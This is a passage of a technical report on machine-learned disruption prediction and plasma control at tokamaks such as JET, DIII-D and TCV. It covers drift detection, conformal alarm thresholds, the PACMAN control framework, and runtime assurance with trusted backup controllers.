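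Disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on slightly different data, is another measure of uncertainty. Murari, Lungaroni and colleagues use 440 decision trees to predict disruptions at JET in *Adaptive Learning for Disruption Prediction in Non-Stationary Conditions*, and one of their rules raises an alarm when more than 80% of the trees classify the plasma as disruptive. A vote near 50% shows that the trees disagree, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Above the highest plasma current in its training data, a decision tree gives the same answer as it does at that current, so all 440 trees can agree about a plasma far outside the data they were trained on.

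Rajput and colleagues used a network designed to give higher uncertainty estimates as inputs move away from the training data. They trained it on one block of DIII-D discharges and tested it on later ones without updating it. Its uncertainty estimates rose as its errors grew, but not by enough. The average gap between its predicted error range and the actual errors was about 3% on test discharges from the training period and 22% on later ones. The rise was a useful sign of drift, but the predicted range would have been too small to use as a safety margin.

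### How well do these monitors detect change?

The EAST experiment replayed 350 discharges from 2015 to 2019 in chronological order and retrained the autoencoder after each one. After the 200th, operators reversed the main magnetic field. The autoencoder's error on healthy plasma jumped in the next discharge, then fell as the model learned from the new conditions. The jump clearly detected a real change, but a single large change is not enough to estimate a detection rate.

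The replay gives better evidence about false alarms. The predictor caught 85.9% of disruptions at least 20 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 6.2% of healthy discharges, or about 11 of 179. The false alarms occurred in discharges with large disturbances or changed operating conditions. A predictor trained on ample EAST data had caught 86.0% of disruptions with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. The difference in false-alarm rates may be due to chance, since it rests on only about 11 false alarms.

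*Adaptive High Learning Rate Probabilistic Disruption Predictors from Scratch* (Vega, Murari and colleagues, 2014) describes a related system on the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade. One part flagged unfamiliar inputs, which engineers used along with wrong predictions to retrain the predictor. The predictor caught 79.7% of disruptions, with 3.4% false alarms. Like the EAST figures, these rates measure how well the system predicted disruptions, not how often it detected that conditions had changed.

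A laboratory could measure how well a monitor detects unfamiliar conditions by introducing known changes into archived data. For example, staff could raise one density signal by 10%, delay another by 50 milliseconds, or replay the first discharges after a wall replacement, and count how many changes the monitor flagged. The same test on unchanged discharges would give the monitor's false-alarm rate.

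Some changes would escape all the monitors described so far. If a familiar pattern of measurements becomes dangerous, every input still looks normal, and only the outcomes of discharges can reveal the change.

Outcomes accumulate slowly. A fall in recall from 95% to 85% would add less than one expected miss over ITER's 580 full-power deuterium-tritium discharges, so it would probably go unnoticed. False alarms are easier to count, if staff can later confirm that they were false.

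### Choosing a threshold with a known miss rate

Conformal prediction uses past outcomes to set an alarm threshold with a bound on its error rate. It works with any model, including a poor one, and makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution.

Suppose a laboratory has recorded n disruptions that it did not use for training. Each gets one score, the highest risk the model reported before the deadline for a useful alarm. A threshold catches a disruption in time if the score reaches it. To keep the chance of a miss at or below a, staff sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the k-th smallest, where

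k = the whole part of a·(n + 1)

The proof needs only one assumption, that the next disruption is exchangeable with the earlier ones. This means that the n + 1 scores would be equally likely to occur in any order. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The predictor misses the next disruption only if its score is below the threshold, which puts it in one of the lowest k places. The chance of this is k/(n + 1), which is at most a. (Tied scores can only lower it.)

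With 199 disruptions and a 5% limit, k is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. A 1% limit requires 0.01·(n + 1) to be at least 1, so the laboratory needs at least 99 disruptions. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score of any past disruption. With fewer, k is zero, and the laboratory can guarantee the limit only by raising an alarm in every discharge. Hsu and Tsukamoto (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control*, give the same minimum as (1 − a)/a, which is 999 disruptions for a 0.1% limit.

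The "+ 1" matters when data are scarce. Engineers can use the same method to limit false alarms by ranking the scores of healthy runs and setting the threshold near the top. Suppose they have 20 healthy runs, want at most 5% false alarms, and choose the 19th-lowest score because 19 is 95% of 20. The next healthy run then has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%, of exceeding the threshold. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, leaves out this correction, so it treats its error rate as approximate.

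A guaranteed miss rate does not make a predictor useful. If one of the 99 past disruptions used for calibration scored only 0.05, guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% requires an alarm threshold of 0.05 or lower, and most healthy discharges might exceed that. *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with models that diagnose bearings. Models trained on one test rig and applied to another chose the right condition out of four only 24–36% of the time, about as often as guessing would. After calibration on the second rig, lists of possible conditions contained the right one at least 90% of the time, but they included an average of 3.0 to 3.8 of the four conditions.

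Mei and colleagues also claim a limit on false alarms that does not follow from their proof. Their rule reports a fault whenever the list contains a faulty condition, even if it also contains "normal". Only one of the four conditions is normal, so a list with two or more entries always triggers a fault report. With lists this long, the rule would probably report most healthy bearings as faulty.

### What the guarantee leaves out

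The 1% is an average over all the sets of past disruptions the laboratory might have collected, so the true miss rate for its actual set may be higher. According to Hsu and Tsukamoto, the true error rate for a fixed calibration set follows a beta distribution. For 99 disruptions and a 1% limit, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds m is (1 − m)⁹⁹, which gives a 37% chance that it is above 1% and a 14% chance that it is above 2%. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, a laboratory that uses the lowest past score would need 299 disruptions.

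The miss rate is also an average over kinds of disruption. If 10% of disruptions come from a loss of vertical control and the predictor misses half of those but none of the others, its overall miss rate is 5%. A separate limit for each kind would solve this, but each limit would need 99 disruptions of that kind for a 1% bound.

The guarantee fails when the plant changes, because the next disruption is then no longer equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. If 99 disruptions at low current all scored above 0.4 and a new kind at high current scores 0.3, the predictor misses all of the new ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), another robotics paper, lists sensor drift, hardware wear and changes in operator behaviour as reasons to recalibrate. Repeated discharges are also a problem, because ten disruptions from one badly planned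 session may be near-copies and so provide much less information than ten independent ones.

A weighted version gives old disruptions less influence. Hsu and Tsukamoto assign each a weight w between 0 and 1, according to how closely it resembles the new conditions. The bound on the miss rate becomes

a + Σ w̃ᵢ·dᵢ, with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + Σ wⱼ)

where dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if old disruption i and the new one traded places. If nothing has changed, every d is zero and the original bound returns. The difficulty is that nobody knows the d values for a regime the machine has not yet entered. Weighting also uses up data. For a 1% limit, the weights must add up to at least 99, so if every past disruption counts half, the laboratory needs 198.

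Adaptive versions adjust the threshold after each outcome. A simple rule is

new threshold = old threshold + γ·(a − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the predictor missed the latest disruption and 0 if it caught it. Each miss lowers the threshold sharply, and each catch raises it slightly. Adding up the changes over T disruptions shows that the observed miss rate differs from a by the total change in the threshold divided by γT. Since the risk score lies between 0 and 1, the threshold cannot move far outside that range, and the difference is at most (1 + γ)/(γT). This holds however the plant changes.

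But the guarantee holds only over the long run. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 21 percentage points after 100 disruptions and takes 2,100 disruptions to fall to 1 point. The rule also relies on missed disruptions to correct itself. It therefore suits a small tokamak that disrupts every day, or a count of false alarms, much better than it suits ITER at full current.

### What to do when the monitor raises an alarm

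When a model is outside what it has learned, the right response depends on its job. An advisory model can abstain by showing "no reliable estimate" instead of a number. If a predictor that triggers protection abstained, it would leave the machine unprotected, so the control system should switch to another trigger, such as a simple threshold on the locked-mode signal. Staff should know that trigger's miss rate beforehand.

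A controller that chooses set points can widen its margins as its uncertainty grows. For example, it might keep the estimated risk plus twice the uncertainty below the limit, which automatically moves the plasma to safer conditions. In the DIII-D coil results, however, the stated uncertainty was too small when the data had drifted, so a fixed extra margin for any input flagged as unfamiliar would be safer. A model that commands the actuators directly can hand over to a backup controller.

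Ending the pulse is the last resort, and an unfamiliar input alone is a weak reason to fire the pellets. It is a better reason to postpone the next discharge until someone has examined the recordings.

*A control oriented strategy of disruption prediction to avoid the configuration collapse* (Murari, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that matches its response to the type of anomaly. It increases heating in the affected region if radiation is unusual, ends the discharge early if the plasma's edge cools, and triggers mitigation if there is a locked mode. The study replayed 1,683 JET discharges to work out which response the system would have made.

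| Response | 542 disruptive discharges | 1,141 healthy discharges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the plasma and carry on | 49% | 18% |
| End the discharge early | 15% | 8% |
| Mitigate | 35% | 9% |
| Alarm too late | 0.7% | – |
| No alarm | 0% | 65% |

The system would have acted in about a third of healthy discharges. Murari and colleagues argue that the heating changes would have done no harm, and that nearly all the unneeded mitigations came after JET's own controls had already intervened. The figures for disruptive discharges are more optimistic than they look, because nobody applied the corrections. "Correct the plasma" means only that a warning came at least 100 milliseconds before the disruption, which the team assumes is enough time.

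When engineers know the conditions in which a model is less accurate, they can use those conditions as alarms. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) describes a learned supervisor for a simulated salt-cooled fission reactor. The supervisor's fast model of the plant was designed to be accurate over months and years, and was less accurate while power was changing. Engineers could therefore switch off the supervisor's advice during power changes without waiting for a monitor to detect unfamiliar conditions. The paper also suggests that a person or program could retire the learned policy once the plant has degraded too far, but it does not test a monitor for detecting that point.

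### Learning from late and rare outcomes

How quickly a model can adapt depends on how soon staff learn the right answer. For the DIII-D coils, sensors provide that answer after every discharge. Rajput and colleagues updated their model each time and reduced its average error on later discharges from 22% to 4%. They then combined five models trained on recent histories of different lengths, from one discharge to 200 (about a week), and gave more weight to those with lower estimated uncertainty. This reduced the absolute error by another 10%.

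Disruption labels are rarer, and the predictor's own actions prevent many from being collected. In the EAST scheme, a correct alarm triggers gas injection, and the discharge then provides only healthy examples for training. The model gets new examples of warning signs only from disruptions it misses, which also provide healthy examples, so a better predictor collects fewer warning signs.

For JET, Murari, Lungaroni and colleagues updated the healthy examples without judging whether an alarm was right. After any alarm, their method adds data from the last healthy discharge before it. Because consecutive discharges are usually similar, this keeps the examples of normal operation current. The method also adds each disruption that the predictor missed or detected too late. They started with one disruption and five healthy discharges, then replayed JET's first campaigns with the metal wall, which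 contained 430 disruptions and 1,998 healthy discharges.

| Predictor | Disruptions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One decision tree, retrained after errors | 93.2% | 14.4% |
| Random forest, retrained after errors | 95.1% | 8.4% |
| Tree ensemble that also uses earlier signal values | 97.4% | 3.8% |
| Tree ensemble that also discards all but the last ten training discharges | 99.3% | 0.9% |

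Forgetting old examples reduced false alarms from 3.8% to 0.9%, which suggests that outdated data were causing many of them. These are impressive results for a predictor that starts with almost no examples. However, they come from the best of several voting rules and ways of forgetting, all tested on the same discharges, so a new campaign would probably give somewhat worse results. With a memory of ten discharges, the predictor could also lose its examples of a rare kind of disruption before that kind happens again.

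The deadline was also lenient. An alarm counted if it came more than 5 milliseconds before the current quench, by which time the plasma may already have lost its heat. The 2024 JET study requires 10 milliseconds for mitigation, and Vega and colleagues give 30 as the minimum at JET. A 30-millisecond deadline lowers the detection rate of APODIS, JET's live predictor, from 98% to 87.5% in the first campaigns with the metal wall.

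### Testing and releasing an updated model

Retraining a disruption predictor with the same program and settings still produces a new model, and a different random seed alone can make the alarms much worse. A laboratory that retrains without retesting could replace a good predictor with a bad one and not find out until the next disruption.

In a careful release, staff train a candidate model between discharges while the approved version keeps running. They recalibrate the candidate's threshold on data it did not train on, then freeze it, as Koshizuka and Yaguchi did. The candidate should then pass a test on a fixed archive that includes every known kind of disruption, to check whether it has forgotten any. After that, it can run in shadow mode, with the old version ready to be restored.

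To be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, the laboratory needs 299 healthy discharges in shadow mode without a false alarm, which takes about 150 hours at one discharge every half hour. A model that changes after every discharge can never complete this test, because each version runs for only one discharge.

In that case, a laboratory can test the updating procedure. Replaying old campaigns in order, as the JET and EAST teams did, shows how the sequence of models would have performed. Staff can then approve the procedure along with automatic limits, such as rejecting any update that misses a disruption in the archive. A replay is weaker evidence than a test of the final model, because future discharges may come in a sequence unlike any in the replay.

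### Should the model keep learning?

Results from JET support both freezing a predictor and retraining it. Over the first three campaigns with the metal wall, APODIS, which was not retrained, did better than Vega and colleagues' predictor, which started from the first disruption, retrained after each miss, and caught 94% of disruptions with 4.2% false alarms. APODIS had the advantage of training on 246 disruptions and 4,070 healthy discharges from the carbon-wall years. By 2014 its detection rate had dropped sharply, and it probably no longer did better than the retrained predictor.

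A new machine has no such stock of data, so its first predictor has to learn as it runs. In *A Comprehensive Strategy of Disruption Prediction*, Murari, Vega and colleagues (2025) report applying adaptive methods to thousands of JET discharges, including those from the last major deuterium-tritium campaign. They chose indicators intended to transfer between machines.

A model that is continually updated can learn to treat a developing fault as normal. If a DIII-D coil slowly loosened, a model updated after every discharge would follow the change and keep predicting the bending accurately. A frozen model's error would grow, which would be evidence that something was wrong. The EAST alarm threshold has the same weakness. Conditions count as unchanged if the first reconstruction error of a discharge is within 50% of the previous discharge's average. An error that grew by 5% per discharge would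 double in 15 discharges without failing that check.

It is better to run both a frozen and an adaptive predictor. On an established machine, the predictor that triggers protection should stay frozen between tested releases, while an adaptive copy runs in shadow mode and a cumulative-sum test tracks the difference between them. Advisory models can update freely because a person decides whether to act on their output. On a new machine, the adaptive predictor has to provide protection from the start, so the machine should run at currents where it can survive the disruptions the predictor misses. Before each increase in current, staff can freeze the latest version, test it and keep it as the reference for the next step.

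## What have learned controllers done on real tokamaks, and what protected the machine?

Researchers can test a disruption predictor on recorded discharges, but not a controller, because the recordings don't show how the plasma would have responded to different commands. They therefore train and test a controller in a simulator, then run it on a real tokamak for a few seconds. The best-documented trials come from DIII-D and TCV, a small tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland.

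### Commanding the magnets directly

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes the first of these trials, in which a single neural network controlled the magnets on TCV. The network replaced the conventional control system, which combines several separate controllers with a real-time calculation of the plasma's shape. It took in about 90 magnetic readings and set the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

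The network learned in a simulator that calculates how coil voltages change the plasma's current and shape. The simulator does not model how heat moves through the plasma, so it cannot predict the pressure or the distribution of current. Instead, the team drew values for these quantities from a range at the start of each simulated run and hid them from the network, which had to find commands that worked across the whole range. Training took one to three days on 5,000 parallel copies of the simulator.

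In the basic test on TCV, the network raised the current, stretched the plasma, moved it by 10 centimetres and ramped it down. Its typical error was 620 amperes in current and 0.75 centimetres in shape, well within the team's goals of 5,000 amperes and 2 centimetres. It later held a strongly elongated plasma, and in another discharge it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. Some quantities, such as the elongation, stayed slightly off target throughout.

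TCV's power supplies can stick at zero output when a coil's current changes direction, so the team penalised currents near zero during training. The network learned to use higher voltages when reversing a current.

A conventional controller started every discharge and handed over to the network at a preset time. The team trained the network to respect operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, by ending the simulation with a large penalty whenever it broke one. This makes violations unlikely in conditions like those in the simulator, but blocking a bad command on the machine requires a limit outside the network. TCV's small size also helped protect the machine, since its plasma carried at most about 1% of the current planned for ITER.

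DIII-D was a harder test because its plasmas are larger and hotter. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) describe the trials there of Next Step Fusion's controller, which used raw magnetic readings to command 18 coils every 250 microseconds. Their simulator included heat transport, but the first controllers trained mostly on plasmas that were cooling down. When one of them was used on a plasma with more heating, it kept the plasma's centre in place but set the total coil current about 15% too low, and the outer edge drifted much closer to the wall.

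The team then retrained with steady pressure over a wide range of values. The new controllers kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre, even when the heating changed. They were less accurate at the X-point, where the magnetic field lines cross near the exhaust. Its height was typically off by 4 centimetres, which the team attributes to the current near the plasma's edge, which the training did not control. The error statistics cover only the last 100 milliseconds of control in each of 11 discharges, so they describe settled plasmas and leave out the transitions, when a controller is more likely to go wrong.

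DIII-D has a separate, faster loop that corrects the plasma's vertical position 20,000 times a second. The team left it on for the first test and switched it off partway through the next, with no visible loss of control. They also ran the network near the end of discharges, so a failure would not spoil other groups' experiments.

For a future power plant, Subbotin and colleagues suggest treating the range of plasmas used in training as normal operation and having machine protection act on anything outside it. This is sensible, but it requires a monitor that can detect when the plasma has left that range, and such monitors miss some kinds of change.

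### Avoiding tearing modes

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller with less direct access to its tokamak, DIII-D. It chose the total power of the heating beams and the triangularity of the plasma's upper half (how D-shaped, rather than oval, the cross-section is). Conventional controllers then calculated the coil currents and the power of each beam.

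Physics simulations of tearing modes are too slow for this kind of training. The team instead used a neural network fitted to past DIII-D discharges, which predicts the normalised pressure β and the likelihood T of a tearing mode 25 milliseconds ahead. The controller's reward depended on a risk threshold k:

reward = β if T < k, otherwise k − T

With k = 0.5 and a normalised pressure of 2, the controller receives a reward of 2 at a predicted risk of 0.49 and −0.01 at a risk of 0.51. It therefore learns to raise the pressure as far as it can without crossing the threshold.

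Under conventional control, a comparable plasma developed a tearing mode after 2.6 seconds and disrupted half a second later. With the learned controller, discharges at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 lasted until the planned end of their main phase, but the discharge at 0.2, the most cautious threshold, disrupted.

The cause was a limit that was absent from the controller's training. Operators had set a minimum beam power to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the cautious controller often reduced the power to that minimum. When an instability developed at 5.5 seconds, the prediction model gave warning of it 300 milliseconds before the disruption. The controller requested still less power, but the limit blocked the request. A fixed limit can therefore cause a failure if the controller was trained without it.

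In a fourth discharge, DIII-D lost control of the plasma current for a reason unrelated to the learned controller. The predicted risk jumped above the threshold and came back down, but the plasma later disrupted because its current was too low. Two of the four discharges that Seo and colleagues describe in detail ended in disruptions.

The strongest evidence for the controller is that two plasmas survived in difficult conditions. Other results are less independent. For example, the controller lowered the predicted risk in 98.6% of unstable cases from the archive, but the model that predicted the risk was also used to train the controller. That model is also sensitive to measurement errors. A 10% error in density changes its risk estimate by about 20%.

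### Planning a ramp-down before the discharge

A learned model can also help without acting during a discharge. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to design a schedule for ending high-performance plasmas. Staff programmed the schedule into TCV by hand, and conventional controllers followed it.

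The schedule set the plasma current, elongation, width and beam power. The team trained a simulator on 311 earlier ramp-downs, only five of which came from the high-performance range. This was enough data because the simulator combines simple equations for energy and particle balance with small neural networks. One of the networks can raise or lower the calculated confinement time by at most 25%.

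The original ramp-down disrupted at about 80,000 amperes with 4 kilojoules of heat left in the plasma. The new schedules aimed for 40,000 amperes and 0.5 kilojoules, and the team tested them in nine discharges. The first reached the target before disrupting, but an old software fault had disturbed the plasma's position, and the team used the next two discharges to fix it. The fourth ended in a vertical displacement because the gap between the plasma and the inner wall differed slightly from the plan, which made the vertical instability grow ten times as fast.

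Wang and colleagues then added random errors in this gap to the simulator and designed new schedules. The last five discharges all ended at low current and energy. Two of them started at 170,000 amperes instead of 140,000, and the team had no ramp-down data for that higher current. One of those two also lost beam power and had a tearing mode from the start, and the simulator had included neither problem.

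The reduction in remaining energy is statistically significant, but the reduction in current is significant only if the two debugging discharges are left out. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. They also note that the schedules were fairly simple and that a human expert with the same simulator might have found similar ones. A fixed schedule is good for safety in that an engineer can inspect it before anyone uses it, but it cannot respond to unexpected events.

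### PACMAN, a common framework for learned models

Each of these teams built its own connection to the machine. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a framework that lets many models share one connection and one set of checks. PACMAN sits at the top of DIII-D's control hierarchy. For example, it might request a total beam power, and software below it would work out what each beam should do. That software can reject a request that breaks a configured limit.

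Data pass through four blocks in one direction. The input block collects the latest measurements and checks that the calculation of the plasma's shape converged, that temperatures are above zero, and that no reading is too old. It passes any error on to the later blocks.

In the model block, each model checks its inputs for reported errors and runs only if they are valid. Its output might be the risk of an instability or an estimate of the plasma's state. The controller block turns these outputs into requests for the actuators. A controller can be a list of thresholds, a conventional feedback rule or a more complex optimiser. If an essential input is missing or a model has reported an error, the controller issues no command.

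PACMAN's output block checks whether controllers have sent conflicting commands to the same actuator. If they have, it sends neither command and informs the operators. Finally, it clamps gas valve voltages, beam power, microwave power, mirror angles and the currents in certain coils between minimum and maximum values. Many of these limits also exist at lower levels of the control system.

Models cannot exchange data with each other, and neither can controllers. This rules out some useful combinations but lets engineers add or remove a model without rewriting the rest. Rothstein told SciTechDaily that the first model took months to install and the second took a couple of days.

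The preprint describes five uses of PACMAN on DIII-D.

| Task | Actuators | Time to run the model | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control pressure and heat insulation by reinforcement learning | Beams, microwaves | 0.8 ms | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms | Under 10 ms (target) |
| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | None | 0.2 ms | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beams | 0.65 ms | About 5 ms |
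| Control density and rotation profiles | Beams, microwaves, gas | 15 ms | 20 ms |

The tearing-mode controller combines a simple rule with a learned survival model, which estimates the probability of a tearing mode within a chosen time. DIII-D's microwave sources (gyrotrons) normally drive current off-centre in the plasma. When the estimated risk rises above 10%, the controller redirects one gyrotron to the layer where a magnetic island would form. Above 20%, it redirects a second, and so on. A filter smooths the risk estimate so that one bad reading does not move a steering mirror.

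A false warning does little harm, since it redirects only one gyrotron, but there is little time to act. The model gives about 200 milliseconds of warning, and a change in mirror angle takes about 100 milliseconds to affect the plasma. The filter uses some of the remaining time, and the second gyrotron starts later than the first. *AI-Driven Event Prediction and Fault-Resilient Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, 2026) reports predictions more than 500 milliseconds ahead, which would leave much more time to respond.

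*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (2025) reports an 82% success rate for the tearing-mode experiment, with two failures, which matches 9 of the 11 discharges in the series. The series began with a reference discharge in which a tearing mode occurred, so the figure seems to measure how often the model predicted correctly rather than how often the controller prevented a tearing mode. In the two failures, the tearing mode was triggered by other instabilities that barely changed the temperature and density profiles, so the model had little to detect.

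In the last discharge of the series, the microwaves suppressed the tearing mode, but it may have returned. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) describes a later analysis of that discharge, in which its algorithm flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds. The flag does not prove that a large island formed, but it is a reason to examine what happens after suppression as well as whether suppression works at first.

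### What PACMAN's rules cover

PACMAN's rules catch faults that software can detect without modelling the plasma, such as an old reading or a request for too much power, but they miss measurements that are plausible but wrong. For example, a density reading that is 10% too high still passes the kinds of checks that the preprint describes if it is recent and above zero.

The conflict rule is also narrow, because it applies only when controllers send conflicting commands to the same actuator. Two controllers can still work against each other through different actuators, for example if one adds gas to slow the plasma's rotation while another adjusts the beams and speeds it up. But three of the five uses in the table command the beams, so running them together could often trigger the rule and leave none of them in control. Rothstein and colleagues call the rule naive and suggest letting one controller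 set a base level while another makes small corrections.

Clamps keep each command within a permitted range, but a permitted beam power can still be wrong for the plasma's current state, and a series of permitted commands can steer the plasma towards an instability. Clamps can also block a necessary action, as the minimum beam power did in Seo and colleagues' experiment. Engineers can reduce that risk by training each controller with the limits it will have on the machine.

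The rule against acting on bad data has a more basic weakness. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that inaction can be more dangerous than a bad action. If the temperature measurement fails while the tearing risk is rising, PACMAN stops sending commands just when the plasma needs a correction. This is more likely than it sounds, because a developing disruption can disable sensors.

Designers also need to specify what an actuator does when it gets "no command". It could hold its last setting, return to a programmed one or switch off. Switching off the beams could cool a stable plasma too quickly, while holding a high setting could push an unstable one over its limit. Rothstein and colleagues suggest that a future version could instead start a designated ramp-down, which would act as a simple backup controller.

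They also say PACMAN is too slow for vertical displacement events. In some DIII-D plasmas, vertical drift grows almost threefold every 1.25 milliseconds. At that rate, a drift of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to about 90 metres in one 20-millisecond cycle if the wall did not stop it. Even in the 2-millisecond cycle, it would grow fivefold. DIII-D's fast vertical loop therefore has to handle these events.

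The clamps run in the same program as the learned models, so a software fault could disable both. The lower-level limits are better protection because they still work if PACMAN fails. ITER's design goes further by putting its interlocks on a separate system.

Researchers can also change some models during an experimental session. For example, they can use the control system's user interface to load new weights for the model that detects fast-particle waves. This is useful in research, where a failed discharge has minor consequences. A plant that relies on the model would need to give every such change the same testing as a new version.

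### From the simulator to the machine

A controller that performs well in simulation can perform poorly on the real machine. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, trained a controller to set how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. They had no accurate physics simulator for rotation, so they fitted 25 neural networks to roughly 18,000 past DIII-D discharges. Each simulated run used one network, picked at random, to simulate the tokamak, so the controller could not rely on the errors of any single network, although errors shared by all 25 would remain.

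In simulation, the controller followed its targets closely. The team then tested it in one DIII-D discharge, where it responded to target changes in a physically reasonable way, but the rotation stayed off target. Late in the discharge, the rotation near the centre jumped for no known reason, then moved back towards the target without help from the controller.

Sonker and colleagues mainly blame the measurements. The simulated plasma supplied smooth profiles, like those software calculates after a discharge, while the real machine supplied noisier real-time estimates. They had tried to train a simulator on the real-time estimates, but these were too noisy for it to learn well. The simulator also lacked the delays of real actuators, and some of the beams and gyrotrons had problems during the session.

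A benchmark from an overlapping team makes simulated controllers easier to compare but has the same limitation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RL4F, which tests controllers on rotation, density, temperature and pressure. The controllers learn offline, meaning from a fixed set of records, and cannot experiment on the machine. Bao and colleagues fitted a reference model to DIII-D data, then replayed the actuator commands from 5,882 real discharges through it. The resulting synthetic discharges are the training data, and the same model is used for testing.

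The benchmark measures how well a controller learns to control the reference model. If that model gets the effect of a gas puff wrong, a controller that learns the same mistake scores well. The small statistical errors in the results do not rule this out, because they describe variation between runs of one model. The benchmark also leaves out ramp-ups and ramp-downs, and its main score is tracking error, so it does not measure how close a controller comes to a disruption.

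No method was best at everything. RAMBO, a method that trains against deliberately unfavourable versions of the simulator, had the lowest average error for rotation but the highest average error for density and temperature. The rankings also changed between the two studies. The table shows the results for rotation.

| Training method | Rank in Sonker and colleagues' simulated tests | Rank in RL4F |
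|---|---|---|
| PPO (the method used on DIII-D) | 1st of 13 | 4th of 12 |
| MOBILE | 3rd of 13 | 12th of 12 |
| RAMBO | 5th of 13 | 1st of 12 |
| MOPO | 12th of 13 | 3rd of 12 |

Both studies used learned models of DIII-D with nearly the same design, but the earlier study tested on three similar discharges and the benchmark on 300 varied ones. Their training data also differed. If rankings change this much between two simulated tests, a high rank in either is weak evidence of performance on the real machine. Bao and colleagues cite the DIII-D trial as verification that policies trained on such models work, but that trial consisted of the single discharge with the lasting offset.

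A more convincing test would run the controller in a simulator that was not used to train it, preferably one built with a different method, and would add real-time noise, actuator delays and hardware faults. Researchers could then check whether the simulator that best predicted one controller's errors on DIII-D also best predicted the next controller's errors.

### How many discharges support each claim?

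Tokamak time is scarce, so most of these results come from only a few discharges. For example, in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to choose gyrotron settings before each DIII-D discharge, then updated the model with the result. They avoided tearing modes in four of eight discharges and report a 117% improvement on past experiments, which implies an earlier success rate of about 23%. A method with that earlier rate would still succeed in at least four of eight discharges about 9% of the time.

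The table gives the range of true success rates consistent with each result, at 95% confidence.

| Result | Successes | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final ramp-down schedules on TCV | 5 of 5 | 48–100% |
| Tearing avoidance by Seo and colleagues | 2 of 4 | 7–93% |
| Tearing-mode series with PACMAN | 9 of 11 | 48–98% |
| Gyrotron settings chosen between discharges | 4 of 8 | 16–84% |

These ranges assume independent discharges, but discharges from one session share the same wall condition, sensors and operators, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even one discharge can show that a network runs fast enough and that the plasma responds to it, but these results cannot support a claim that a controller fails less than once in a hundred discharges.

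The gap is much larger for a power plant. The learned controllers in these experiments ran for a few seconds at a time, while an 18-month plant run lasts about 47 million seconds. Even 1,000 five-second discharges without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one every 28 minutes.

Short discharges also leave out slow processes. ITER's current distribution will take hundreds of seconds to settle, but the DIII-D records used by Sonker and colleagues cover about four seconds per discharge. Over years, neutrons will damage sensors and actuators, so Rothstein is developing controllers that tolerate such failures. Maintenance also changes the plant. Each of Subbotin and colleagues' networks works with only one wiring arrangement of DIII-D's coils.

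Human review between runs also protects today's experiments, but a power plant would mostly lack it. Physicists examine the data after each PACMAN experiment and adjust the controllers before the next run. They can find a drifting sensor or an odd command within minutes, while the machine is idle. In a plant that runs for months without stopping, the controller would keep acting on the bad reading while staff looked for the fault.

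## How can a learned controller be kept within safe limits while it runs?

Engineers can use a controller they do not fully trust if a simpler system can overrule it in time. Runtime assurance is one such arrangement, in which a monitor checks the plant's state and the learned controller's commands. If a command would lead to danger, the system changes it or hands control to a trusted backup. Unlike PACMAN's clamps on DIII-D, which apply the same limits to a command whatever the plasma is doing, runtime assurance takes the plasma's state into account.

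### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance comes partly from factory software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, an architecture designed to let a plant replace its control programs without stopping, even if the new program has errors. Simplex keeps a simple, proven controller ready to take over from the new one. In a demonstration, the researchers invited spectators to put bugs into a program while it balanced a rod upright, and the bugs could not make the balancing worse than before.

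Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

In a tokamak, the learned controller would propose a command, such as a heating power. A monitor would predict whether the backup controller could still keep the plasma within its limits after that command. If it could, the command would go through. Otherwise, a switch would pass control to the backup. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can retrain the learned controller without repeating that work.

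*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where the untrusted controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dived from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system always uses that one manoeuvre, which engineers had tested in advance.

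### How early the switch must act

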